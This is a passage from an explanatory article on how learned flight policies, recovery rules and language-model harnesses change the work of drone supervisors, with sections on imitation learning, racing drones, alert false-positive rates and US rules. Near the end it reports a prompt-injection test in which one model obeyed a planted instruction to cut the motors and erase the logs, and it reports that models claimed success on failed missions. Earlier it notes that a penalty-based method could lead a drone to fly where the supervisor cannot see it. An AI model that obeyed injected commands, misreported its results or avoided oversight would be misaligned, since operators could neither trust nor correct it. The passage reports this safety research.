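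A policy can also learn the wrong rule from good recordings. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy on about 5.5 million frames of flight by an automated expert in simulated forests. On recordings kept out of training, its commands typically differed from the expert's by only 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 of its test flights. The policy had learned to repeat the last command sent to the drone, which was one of its inputs and is nearly always almost the same as an expert's next command. Swapping in the last command from a different moment changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, whereas swapping the camera image changed it by only 0.01.

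### DAgger, step by step

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the pilot's corrections in the places where the policy actually takes the drone. Ross and colleagues used it like this:

1. A pilot flies the drone, and the software records images and commands.
2. An algorithm trains a first policy on the recording.
3. The policy flies the drone. The pilot watches the camera picture and moves the joystick as if flying, but the drone follows the policy.
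4. The algorithm adds these images and joystick commands to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. The team repeats steps 3 and 4 several times and keeps the policy that best matches the pilot on its own flights.

Their drone weighed 420 grams and flew forward at a fixed speed. The policy chose only the sideways speed, as a weighted sum of measurements *x* taken mainly from the image, such as edges, texture and apparent motion:

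sideways speed = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Training sets the weights *w*. Indoors, among artificial trees, the pilot had to rescue the drone less often after each round and not at all after the third. Outdoors, the team trained on about a kilometre of flight in a park and 1.2 kilometres in dense forest, less than 20 minutes of flying in each. The final policy averaged about 50 metres between failures in the park and 40 in the forest. The pilot managed about 80 metres in the forest.

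In the park, 29 per cent of failures involved a tree outside the camera's view, typically one the drone had just avoided and then hit sideways. More corrections would probably not have fixed this, because the policy had no memory of what it had passed.

DAgger can outperform copying even when copying has more training data. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot learned to retrieve objects from a pile. With 26,373 training examples, copying succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time and DAgger 87.8 per cent. With more than four times as many examples, copying reached only 78.8 per cent. Drone researchers still use DAgger, for instance to train a policy in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026).

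### Letting the pilot decide when to step in

Step 3 is awkward for pilots because they can't feel the drone respond, which makes it hard to judge how far to push the stick. Ross's pilots tended to turn too hard. The team added a line on the screen to show where each command would take the drone, and let pilots label a replay at a third of normal speed. The team also had to let pilots take control of the drone to prevent crashes.

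*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trains a policy on real human takeovers. HG stands for human-gated. A person watches the policy, takes full control when it gets into trouble, steers back to safety and then hands control back. Only the person's commands during the takeover go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars. The policy trained this way had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while copying had one collision and left the road six times. The test was too short to establish much. The method also suits a driver holding the wheel better than a remote supervisor, and Kelly and colleagues warn that it is unsuitable where the person can't quickly spot danger and react. That rules out much fleet supervision, given how long some of Wing's pilots took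 to notice a change in the weather.

Training can start with demonstrations and move on to takeovers once the policy is good enough to be worth correcting. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, tested this with four people and a simulated quadrotor that had to land within half a metre of the centre of a pad. Each person trained policies with 4, 8, 12 and 20 flights, using demonstrations alone, interventions alone, or half of each.

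After 20 flights, the mixed method landed successfully 90 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for demonstrations alone. Interventions alone did worst, because the policy started out behaving randomly and took longer to learn stable behaviour. The mixed method also used 38 per cent fewer recorded human commands, about two and a half minutes' worth at the drone's 10.5 commands a second. But the participants still had to watch every flight, so they didn't save 38 per cent of their time. With only four participants, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

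### Letting the machine ask for help

A supervisor with several drones can't watch each one continuously. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot ask for help when either of two scores is too high. One is novelty, measured by how much several separately trained copies of the policy disagree about what to do. The other is:

risk = 1 − estimated chance of completing the task

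The supervisor sets a budget for requests for help, such as 1 per cent of time steps. The software then sets two thresholds, one for novelty and one for risk, so that about 1 per cent of past situations exceed each. Because either threshold can trigger a request, the total can go over budget. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent, almost 2 per cent together.

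The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger completed the task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. It also received about twice as many human commands per training run as HG-DAgger, which may explain some of the difference. The study with ten people is more persuasive. Each person supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and people gave fewer commands with ThriftyDAgger.

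Those robots could wait for help. A multicopter can hover while it waits, but a winged drone needs somewhere to circle, and neither can wait if it sends the request half a second before a collision. A drone may also fail to request help at all. Lee's forest drone had a fallback that braked when several prediction networks disagreed, but in a set of 27 recorded crashes, the fallback was never active in the last second before impact. Networks can agree on a wrong prediction, and a system that requests help only when they disagree would then not alert the supervisor.

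A robot can learn when to ask for help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the learned rule produced takeovers similar to those of a method that needs constant oversight. The expert in that comparison was another trained policy, so no person had to stop other work to respond.

### An orchard and a simulated forest

Few teams have done this kind of training on real robots, partly because of noisy sensors and control delays, according to *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025) did it in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, using a 1.8-kilogram drone that flew between rows of trees at 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace. The policy controlled only the drone's heading, and pilots corrected the policy in three rounds. The times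 below divide the team's total of about 35 minutes in proportion to the number of recorded commands.

| Stage | Pilot commands recorded | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | 23,557 | 26 minutes |
| Round 1 | 5,193 | 6 minutes |
| Round 2 | 2,507 | 3 minutes |
| Round 3 | 630 | 40 seconds |

The average intervention rate fell below 10 per cent by the end. An adapted version of Ross's forest method also improved, but it still needed significantly more help. In orchards not used in its training, the new policy flew a walnut row unaided but needed help at some points in a denser almond orchard.

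Thirty-five minutes is impressively little, but it leaves out about two hours of collecting images to train the vision network and all the time the pilots spent watching without touching the sticks. Interventions may have fallen both because the policy was getting better and because the pilots were waiting longer to step in. Wei and colleagues found that as the policy improved, pilots struggled to judge whether it was about to crash and tended to hold back until the last moment. The team hid from the pilot which of three policies was flying, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the pilots' growing delay over time.

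Lee's experiments in a simulated forest show how misleading a policy's results can be when an expert is supervising it. An automated expert with complete knowledge of the obstacles watched each policy and took over when a safety check failed. Lee then tested the policies without the expert in different forests.

| Policy | Missions completed with the expert | Policy's share of that flying | Missions completed alone |
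|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 73.6% | About 50% | 0% |
| One round of DAgger | 82.6% | 63% | 21.1% |
| Two rounds of DAgger | 94.0% | 64% | 12.8% |

In the last row, success under supervision rose while success without it fell. Four attempts at a third round, including versions that hid the last command or varied the weight of the training examples, reached only 11 to 16 per cent. This may be partly because the policies still tended to copy their last command. They also flew much more than the expert did in directions where they had no valid camera information.

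A safety layer that needed no training helped most. It stored the positions of nearby obstacles for 15 seconds and limited movement towards them or into areas outside the camera's view. With this layer, the one-round policy completed 52.2 per cent of missions and its crash rate fell from 72.2 to 22.2 per cent, but it ran out of time far more often. This suggests that not every failure comes from too few corrections.

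### Correction or penalty?

DAgger treats the pilot's commands as the right answer. A takeover can also be evidence that the policy was doing something wrong just before it. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use only this evidence as the reward for reinforcement learning:

reward = −1 for the last command before a takeover, 0 for every other command

The policy then learns to avoid situations that make people step in. This suits a supervisor who can recognise bad flying but isn't a skilled pilot, because the policy doesn't have to copy their commands and can learn to fly better than they do. In simulated tests, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, and its advantage was larger when the expert was less skilled. The method also worked on a real robot arm, but Luo and colleagues didn't test it on drones.

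Some methods draw a further conclusion from the times when nobody intervened, and treat them as approval. Each reading relies on something different about the person:

| How the algorithm reads the data | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The pilot's commands are correct | The pilot flies well, even just after taking over |
| The command before a takeover was bad | The pilot steps in because of bad flying, and soon after it |
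| Flight without a takeover was good | The pilot was watching and would have stepped in |

The last assumption is doubtful for someone supervising twenty drones, but uncorrected flight can still be useful for training. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) tested a robot on tasks such as folding boxes and hanging up jackets. After two rounds, the robot got an average of 80 per cent of the way through its tasks when it trained on whole corrected runs, compared with 70 per cent when it trained only on the takeovers.

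RLIF deliberately rewards a policy for not being interrupted, which is an incentive that Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove. A drone could then collect fewer penalties by flying where the supervisor can't see it well, and the masked updates that Conrad and colleagues use wouldn't prevent this.

### One second late

Suppose a policy flies a drone straight at a tree at 5 metres per second. A prompt pilot would take over 15 metres away, but this one reacts a second late, at 10 metres. The drone has to move 2 metres sideways to miss the tree. With constant sideways acceleration, it needs:

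acceleration = 2 × sideways distance ÷ time²

A pilot who takes over promptly, 15 metres from the tree, has 3 seconds to avoid it and needs a sideways acceleration of 0.44 metres per second squared. A pilot who takes over late, at 10 metres, has 2 seconds and needs 1 metre per second squared, more than twice as much. The drone misses the tree either way, but the late takeover adds a hard swerve to the training data instead of a gentle turn.

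At ten samples a second, the missing second contains ten bad commands. HG-DAgger leaves them out, so the policy gets no instruction for that second. A method that treats uncorrected flight as approval is worse, because it marks all ten as good. RLIF penalises the last one, and reinforcement learning passes part of the penalty back to earlier commands. If each command gets 90 per cent of the penalty of the one after it, the first bad command gets 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, of the full penalty. A harmless command a second before that still gets about 14 per cent, until the algorithm has seen enough flights in which similar commands did no harm.

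One fix is to mark a fixed period before every takeover as bad. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that Expert Intervention Learning does this. In the example, a one-second window would catch all ten bad commands, but if the pilot had reacted faster, the same window would mark good commands as bad.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) ask the expert roughly how tolerant they were of errors before each takeover. Their model assumes that a person steps in when the errors over a recent period add up to more than this tolerance. Suppose a pilot with a tolerance of 10 takes over, while a pilot with a tolerance of 5 lets another flight continue. The errors in the first flight must have added up to more than 10, and those in the second to no more than 5. From many such comparisons,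 an algorithm learns which actions lead to large errors and trains the policy to avoid them, even where it has no human command to copy.

In simulations of driving and of a humanoid, this reduced crashes compared with methods that ignored the delay. It depends on people being honest and roughly accurate about how late they were. Some delays happened without instruction, because the expert hadn't reacted in time or was waiting to see whether the software would recover.

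*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that lets the operator return a robot hand to any point in the previous five seconds, so the correction can begin before the error is obvious. A real drone can't undo a bad approach to a tree, but a simulated flight can be restarted from an earlier point. *AeroRSI* (2026) does this with failed flights and tries other actions, without a human pilot. The original policy resumed control after each of 1,048 such repairs and reached its target 57 per cent of the time. The flights that failed again typically did so only 14 actions after the original failure, which suggests that many needed more than one correction.

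A late takeover is also more dangerous in itself. In the driving study *RoG-DAgger* (2026), delaying an expert's takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the collision rate from 11.1 to 28.0 per cent. Taking over earlier than the system's normal trigger brought no clear benefit.

### Inconsistent pilots and rare dangers

Pilots also differ in style, and averaging their commands in training can be as dangerous as blending commands in flight. If some pilots pass a tree on the left and others on the right, a policy trained on both may fly straight at it. Wei's pilots sometimes flew above the trees or very slowly, which was safe but made training results inconsistent. The team fixed the height and speed and let the pilots correct only the heading. This made the data more consistent, but the policy couldn't learn that slowing down is sometimes the best response.

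The first moments of a takeover are a particularly poor example to copy, because a surprised person may hesitate or push the stick too far. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, leaves out the start of each takeover. That seems sensible, but on a drone it could remove the turn that prevented the crash.

Rare dangers are harder to train for. If a bird attack happens once in 100 hours of flight, 35 minutes of training data have less than a 1 per cent chance of including one. Even when a pilot demonstrates the right response, thousands of routine commands can outweigh a few seconds of it. The last round of corrections in the orchard made up only 2 per cent of the training data. The robot-hand system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* reserves a fixed share of every training batch for new corrections, which helps, but someone still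 has to encounter the danger or stage it safely.

### Learning after release

An aircraft certificate covers a particular design, including its software. A drone that adjusted its own policy after every takeover would soon be flying software that no regulator had examined. It is more practical to record takeovers across the fleet, retrain the policy on the ground, and install the new version only after testing and any approval the change requires.

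Each new version of a policy needs proper testing because more data can make it worse. Lee's success rate fell after the second round, and Ross's drone also did slightly worse in dense forest after its second round, then improved after the third. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new policy needs a takeover in fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, an operator has to complete about 3,000 representative flights without a takeover.

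A new policy has to be tested by letting it fly, first in simulation and then on a few drones over empty ground. Running it without giving it control on drones that the old policy is flying, then comparing the two policies' commands, would save time and can catch gross errors. But this has the same weakness as copying, because the new policy is never tested in the places where its own mistakes would take the drone. Lee's first policy matched the expert almost perfectly before failing every flight.

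Runtime assurance can limit the damage from a new policy if the monitor and backup stay unchanged and don't depend on how the policy flies. Engineers would still have to check that the new policy doesn't trigger the backup much more often and that it flies safely after it regains control. If it fails either check, the update could add to the supervisor's work instead of reducing it as intended.

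## How far learned flight reduces the supervisor's work

A new policy saves the supervisor work only if the drone needs less help per flight or per hour than before. For a fleet, a rough formula is:

calls per hour = drones in the air × (problems per drone-hour × share the drone can't solve + false alarms per drone-hour)

Suppose 20 drones are in the air. Each has a problem once every 10 hours, solves 90 per cent of its problems by itself, and raises a false alarm once every 20 hours. The supervisor gets 20 × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05) = 1.2 calls an hour, and five out of six are false alarms.

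A drone that flies better has fewer problems, and one that can recover by itself leaves fewer of them to the supervisor. But the supervisor still has to watch it constantly unless it also asks for help when it needs it. The studies below mostly report lap times, crashes or completed missions, so estimating calls for help per hour from their results takes some guesswork. The orchard study measured interventions, which fell below 10 per cent, but a pilot watched that drone throughout.

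### Racing drones

The most impressive flying by learned policies has been in races. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone called Swift that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift learned to fly in simulation, and the team then used recordings from the real track to make the simulation more accurate. It responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots.

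Of Swift's ten losses, four were due to collisions with the opponent, four to collisions with a gate, and only two to being slower. Human pilots can slow down when they have a clear lead, but Swift had no information about its opponent and flew just as aggressively whether it was ahead or behind.

The next big step came at a competition in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025, where the organisers banned external tracking systems. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, which used one camera and its motion sensors. It flew two laps through 11 gates in as little as 16.56 seconds and reached about 100 km/h. It beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, although neither finalist recorded a finishing time. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that no AI-controlled drone had previously beaten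 a human pilot in an international racing competition.

MonoRace's policy is a small neural network that commands the motors directly 500 times a second, without the usual chain of controllers. The team trained several versions, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. The most reliable version completed the course in about 23 seconds and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. At 23 seconds per flight, that is five failures in about 16 minutes, or roughly 18 an hour. This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary flying, because Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to development work or hardware, and a delivery drone flies far less aggressively. They don't report interventions, but even a drone that can beat a world champion may need someone standing by on every flight.

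A human won the next championship, in January 2026. TII Racing's drone flew the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds (DroneLife, *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance*, 2026), but lost a best-of-nine final to the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Each had won four heats when the drone clipped a gate in the last one and failed to recover. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, only one finished cleanly.

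### Why a street is harder than a racecourse

A racing drone can work out where it is from the gates, because it has a map of them and their exact size. In simplified form, the calculation is:

distance to gate = focal length × true width ÷ width in the image

If a drone's camera has a focal length of 400 pixels, a gate 1.5 metres wide that spans 100 pixels in the image is 6 metres away. If the gate were really 1.2 metres wide, it would be only 4.8 metres away, and the drone would reach it sooner than its software predicted. Streets have no standard gates, so a drone flying between buildings has to measure its position against walls, trees and parked vans of unknown size, some of which will have moved by the next day.

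Bahnam and colleagues say their vision system relies heavily on the gates' rectangular shape. It also can't detect other drones. That limitation didn't matter in the races against people, but in a race with three other autonomous drones, their drone flew into a slower one.

Competition teams spend days to weeks preparing for each track, according to *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026). In *Vision-Guided MPPI for Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that policies trained to fly directly from camera images often fit one layout too closely. Their system uses a depth camera to estimate the space around each gate and compares thousands of simulated paths as it flies. It got through unfamiliar tracks where the team had moved or tilted gates.

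Learned policies are also becoming more flexible. *SkyDreamer* (2025) races a real drone directly from camera images, whereas earlier champion-level systems used separate modules for vision and control. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a single policy that flew unseen tracks in simulation and on real hardware with no further training. This is progress on the days-to-weeks problem, though the task is still limited to flying through gates.

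The AI Grand Prix tested how teams cope when they don't know exactly where the gates will be. About 3,000 teams entered, and the first physical round took place in California in September 2026 (Troha, 2026, *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*). Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that a Czech team reached the final with a drone that found one gate, flew through it carefully and only then looked for the next. Another team's drone took off at full speed and crashed into the first gate. Despite its caution, the Czech team also broke two of its four drones.

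Better flying may not save a delivery supervisor much work. Wing's drones cruise well above most obstacles, and in the simulator test its pilots spent most of their effort dealing with crewed aircraft. A policy that turns more tightly around a gate doesn't help with that task. Better flying could help much more in inspecting buildings or searching a forest, where obstacles cause many of the interventions.

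### Recovering without help

Human racing pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't train Swift to do this. After the 2026 final, TII researcher Aaesha Al Shehhi told Dajani that recovery was the difference between Kim and her team's drone. She said unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera, and disturbances from a nearby drone can affect the sensors until the drone loses control.

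MonoRace could recover from some faults. A bent cable corrupted camera images during hard acceleration, but the software rejected the bad parts of each image and used the motion sensors and any good frames to keep flying. The drone completed both laps on a flight with half its images corrupted. On another, with 75 per cent corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

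If the camera picture disappears altogether, the right response depends on the cause. A drone that is briefly dazzled can hover until the picture returns, but in a dark passage the picture won't return while the drone hovers, and its battery will run low. Zhang and Jiao (2026), in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, tested both cases in simulation, with one camera failure that lasted eight seconds wherever the drone was and another that covered a 1.35-metre stretch of the route.

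The recovery rules are handwritten, but they can be added to a learned controller without retraining it. When the picture disappears, the drone brakes and backs up about half a metre along the path it has just flown. If the picture returns, the software treats a dark place as the cause, and the drone rejoins its route and flies through it the next time. If the picture doesn't return, the drone hovers for six seconds and then flies on.

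The table gives the number of flights completed out of 96. MPPI is a controller that compares many simulated paths at each step, and SimpleFlight is a learned policy.

| Controller | Camera fails for eight seconds | Camera fails in one place |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI, hover and wait | 93 | 0 |
| MPPI alone | 70 | 69 |
| MPPI with recovery rules and a stored map | 93 | 85 |
| SimpleFlight alone | 66 | 78 |
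| SimpleFlight with recovery rules | 94 | 83 |

Backing up helps because the drone returns to a view it has already seen. Its position estimate drifts at about the same rate whether it stops or carries on, but familiar surroundings let the software remove most of the error once the picture returns. The rules also slow the drones down. Those using SimpleFlight typically finished a 32-second route 9 to 13 seconds late.

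With the rules, SimpleFlight's unfinished flights fell from 48 in 192 to 15. If every unfinished flight needed a person, the rules would cut calls to the supervisor for this kind of fault by more than two-thirds. The number of calls per hour also depends on how often cameras fail in service, which the test can't measure because every flight had exactly one failure.

Speed is a bigger limitation. These drones flew at about 0.19 metres per second, and Zhang and Jiao calculate that at 0.34 metres per second, stopping could use up the half-metre they allow for backing up. A drone flying at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres to brake. The idea might still work at that speed, but the drone would have to back up much further, and the error in its position would be larger.

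*Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (Iscan and Temiz, 2026) describes software for fixed-wing drones, which can't back up. The software adds learned corrections to the autopilot's target airspeed, height and heading. In a strong crosswind, for example, it might compare a few small changes of heading, discard any that look risky and choose the one with the best predicted result. It can always choose to change nothing. Only the original autopilot directly moves the control surfaces.

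In simulation, learned flight reduced the typical path error from 339 metres to 45. Most of the gain came in the scenarios where the autopilot alone did worst, which are also where a supervisor would be most likely to step in. But airspeed error rose, which could be dangerous because a winged aircraft stalls if it flies too slowly. The simulated aircraft weighed 1.56 kilograms and started at 140 metres per second (504 km/h), a speed chosen as a stress test, so the errors in metres are a poor guide to how a normal small drone would perform. The comparison measures tracking and does not show how often a supervisor would intervene.

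### Language models in command

Large language models could save a different kind of work by letting a person describe a mission instead of programming it. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connect language models to the ArduPilot and PX4 autopilots. Their harness sends the model a request in plain English, carries out the commands the model outputs and returns the results, repeating this until the model signals that the mission is finished. The autopilot still stabilises the drone.

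They tested the models on ten missions:

- Six were routine: take off, hold and land; fly to a point; fly a square; upload and fly a plan; return to launch; and change an autopilot setting.
- One required the model to find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return.
- One was a sixteen-waypoint survey that the model had to supervise.
- Two tested safety. One ordered the drone to a point 50 km away, outside its geofence, and the other contained a planted instruction to cut the motors and erase the flight logs.

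In simulation, eight of eleven models passed at least 90 per cent of the routine missions with ArduPilot, and seven did with PX4. These scores leave out whether the drone held its position for about ten seconds on the first mission, as instructed. Counting that hold, one model reached 90 per cent with ArduPilot and three did with PX4. The models had no clock and could let time pass only by making another request, so 26 of 110 holds came within two seconds of the target. The scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers repeated some failed trials after fixing their software.

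A simple script passed all the routine missions, and it was faster than the models and kept exact timing. The models are more useful when nobody has worked out the task in advance. They completed the hospital mission in 37 of 51 trials, which is promising but far from good enough to leave them unattended. On the long survey, they passed only three of nine trials.

The real flights used quadcopters under 250 grams in netted cages, with a 3-metre height limit and a speed limit of 2 metres per second. Of 27 scored flights, 25 passed. In one test, five models each had to roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, then fly a metre that way. All five succeeded on both drones, but the ten successes took 20 attempts. A safety pilot held a kill switch throughout, so these flights needed at least one person per drone.

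The safeguards worked well when the model had no control over them. Software on the ground checked every command against limits on height, speed and position. In 110 simulated trials, the models were ordered to leave the geofence. They sent no command to do so in 48 trials, and the software blocked the command in the other 62.

A confirmation step was much weaker. Before carrying out a dangerous command, the software sent the model a warning and a one-time code to return to confirm the command. One model, Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off, followed the planted instruction, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials, though the simulated drone was on the ground each time. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a confirmation that the model can't give, such as a button the operator presses. That is sensible, but it gives some of the work back to a person.

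Of the 1,037 scored trials, 124 failed, or about one in eight. The harness sent no further instructions after the opening request, so the study has no intervention rate, but a supervisor would probably have wanted to step in at least that often. In 62 of the failed trials, the model reported success, so a supervisor who relied on the final report would have missed half the failures. In one of these, the model declared its mission complete while giving a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. In 28 of the 62, a message from the researchers' own software was false or easy to misread, such as "success" for a movement command that the autopilot had accepted but not yet carried out.

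### Knowing when to ask for help

A drone could make better requests for help by monitoring a measurement that changes before the flight fails, such as its estimate of its own uncertainty. MonoRace uses a Kalman filter, which combines predicted motion with sensor readings and calculates how far off its position estimate might be. If the filter gives a typical error of half a metre in each direction, and errors follow a bell curve, the drone is within about a metre of its estimate in any one direction 95 per cent of the time.

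This fails when a sensor is wrong in a way that the filter doesn't allow for. In hard turns, MonoRace's accelerometer reached its limit and gave readings so bad that the drone crashed. The team added a check that compared the readings with a physical model of the drone. When the two differed too much, the software used the model's prediction and increased its stated uncertainty, so it relied more on the camera. One policy crashed on two of four flights before the change and completed all three afterwards, though three flights are too few to show that the fix was reliable.

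The policy receives only the position estimate and treats it as exact, so it doesn't become more cautious when the uncertainty rises. That uncertainty could also be used to trigger a request for help, but a racing drone has nobody to ask and couldn't wait for an answer. Another common measure of uncertainty, disagreement between several networks, gave no warning just before the crashes in Lee's simulated forest.

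Failure prediction estimates the chance that a flight will go wrong within a certain time. Engineers can train a predictor on earlier flights, or project the drone's current path forward and check whether it hits anything. In one crash that Bahnam and colleagues replayed, the original estimate of the drone's position was wrong. With the corrected estimate, the predicted path led straight into a gate.

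A failure predictor trained in simulation can learn the wrong warning signs. MonoRace's simulator predicted completion times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it didn't accurately reproduce the vision errors that caused some real crashes. Real failures make better training data, but reliable drones rarely fail, so there are few examples to learn from.

Engineers then have to choose the score above which the drone alerts the supervisor. Suppose they have scores from 999 normal flights and want false alarms on at most 1 per cent of normal flights. They can sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 990th. A new normal flight is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it scores higher than the 990th is 10 in 1,000. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, but the new flight has to resemble the old ones, so a threshold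 set in summer may produce many more false alarms in winter.

Engineers have to calculate the chance of missing a real failure separately. If they have scores from 19 failed flights, they could set the threshold at the lowest score, and a new failure of the same kind would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below it. If only 1 flight in 1,000 fails, collecting those 19 examples takes about 19,000 flights. This threshold may conflict with the one that limits false alarms. If so, engineers have to accept more false alarms or more missed failures, or find a better score.

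The warning must also arrive early enough to be useful. Under Zhang and Jiao's rules, the drone detects a lost picture after 0.15 seconds and gives up after 12 seconds without one. If it called the supervisor only then, its position estimate would already have drifted badly. Calling after 0.15 seconds would interrupt the supervisor for many problems that the drone was about to solve itself.

### Why most alerts can be false

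Suppose 1 flight in 1,000 needs help. A detector catches 95 per cent of those flights and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 flights, 100 need help, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900, so only 95 of its 1,094 alerts are correct, or about 9 per cent. In general:

share of correct alerts = *s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

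Here *s* is the share of real problems the detector catches, *b* is the share of flights that need help and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table gives the results for 100,000 flights, with *s* fixed at 95 per cent.

| Flights that need help | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
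| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

If the drone becomes ten times as reliable and needs help on 1 flight in 10,000, the number of alerts falls by only about 8 per cent, because nearly all of them were already false. Cutting false alarms to a tenth instead would reduce the number of alerts by 82 per cent. Once the drone is reliable enough, improving the detector saves the supervisor far more work than improving the drone's flying.

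Even the detector whose alerts are right only 9 per cent of the time could be worth having. If each flight lasts ten minutes, watching all 100,000 would take almost 17,000 hours, while checking 1,094 alerts for a minute each would take about 18 hours. But so many false alarms could lead the supervisor to dismiss a real one, and nobody would be watching the five flights that need help but that the detector misses.

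These figures assume one decision per flight. A detector that decides once a second, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, would raise about six false alarms in a ten-minute flight. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless we know whether it is per check, per flight or per hour.

### Rarer calls and harder cases

Some people worry that better autonomy makes supervisors less ready for the problems that remain. Suppose a supervisor watches 20 drones during an eight-hour shift. If each drone needs help once in 10 hours, the supervisor handles 16 calls per shift. If each needs help once in 1,000 hours, the supervisor handles about one call every six shifts and gets little practice.

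The remaining calls are also likely to be harder, because the drone has already solved the easy ones. In Zhang and Jiao's simulation, SimpleFlight alone failed to finish 30 flights with a temporary camera failure and 18 with a dark stretch. Adding the recovery rules reduced the camera-failure cases to 2, but the dark-stretch cases only to 13. Those 13 would be difficult for a supervisor too, since there is no camera picture and the drone's reported position may be wrong.

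The opposing view is that people should never have been relied on to protect against fast failures, because they react too slowly. Language models are also too slow. A typical response took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 9 to 46 metres. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that emergency stops belong in separate, predictable software.

The second view is stronger for anything that has to happen within a few seconds. Giving supervisors easy problems to keep them in practice wouldn't make them fast enough, and simulator training would keep up their skills more safely. But someone still has to deal with the cases that the automatic systems can't solve, and be able to understand them after hours of quiet, so this doesn't mean supervisors can stop paying attention altogether.

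How much work is left for the supervisor depends largely on whether the drone can give them time to respond. When Zhang and Jiao's drones hovered in the dark stretch, none finished the route, but 83 of 96 avoided a serious loss of control for the rest of the short flight. A supervisor who knew about the dark stretch could have told a hovering drone to back out, which takes knowledge of the site and a little time but no manual piloting skill. A fixed-wing drone would instead need a safe place, chosen before the flight, where it can circle without a camera.

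## What the law requires of the human supervisor

US law requires a person who can direct the drone, however rarely it needs help. The main rules for small civil drones, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, date from 2016 and are built around one remote pilot with one aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for flight beyond visual line of sight. Under the proposal, a company would take on most of the pilot's responsibility, and the person watching the flight would no longer have a joystick. European law allows some flights in which nobody can intervene.

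### Part 107 and the "ability to direct"

Section 107.19 of the eCFR's *Part 107*, the government's online text of the regulations, sets out the central duties. The remote pilot is "directly responsible" for the flight, has "final authority" over it, and "must have the ability to direct the small unmanned aircraft" so that the flight complies with the rules. Section 107.35 bars anyone from acting as remote pilot or visual observer for "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time".

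Section 107.19 requires the remote pilot to have the ability to direct the drone. It doesn't mention control sticks, so a pilot who can order the drone to hover, return or land arguably meets the requirement. When a person without a pilot certificate is at the controls, section 107.12 sets a stricter standard: the remote pilot must have "the ability to immediately take direct control". This standard doesn't cover software, so a learned policy can fly under looser supervision than a trainee. That probably seemed reasonable in 2016, when most autopilots followed a programmed route and were more predictable than trainees. It is harder to defend for a neural network whose behaviour in unfamiliar situations nobody can predict.

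The pilot needs a working command link even if the whole flight is preprogrammed. The National Academies explain that the pilot must be able to take direct command to avoid collisions and give way to other aircraft.

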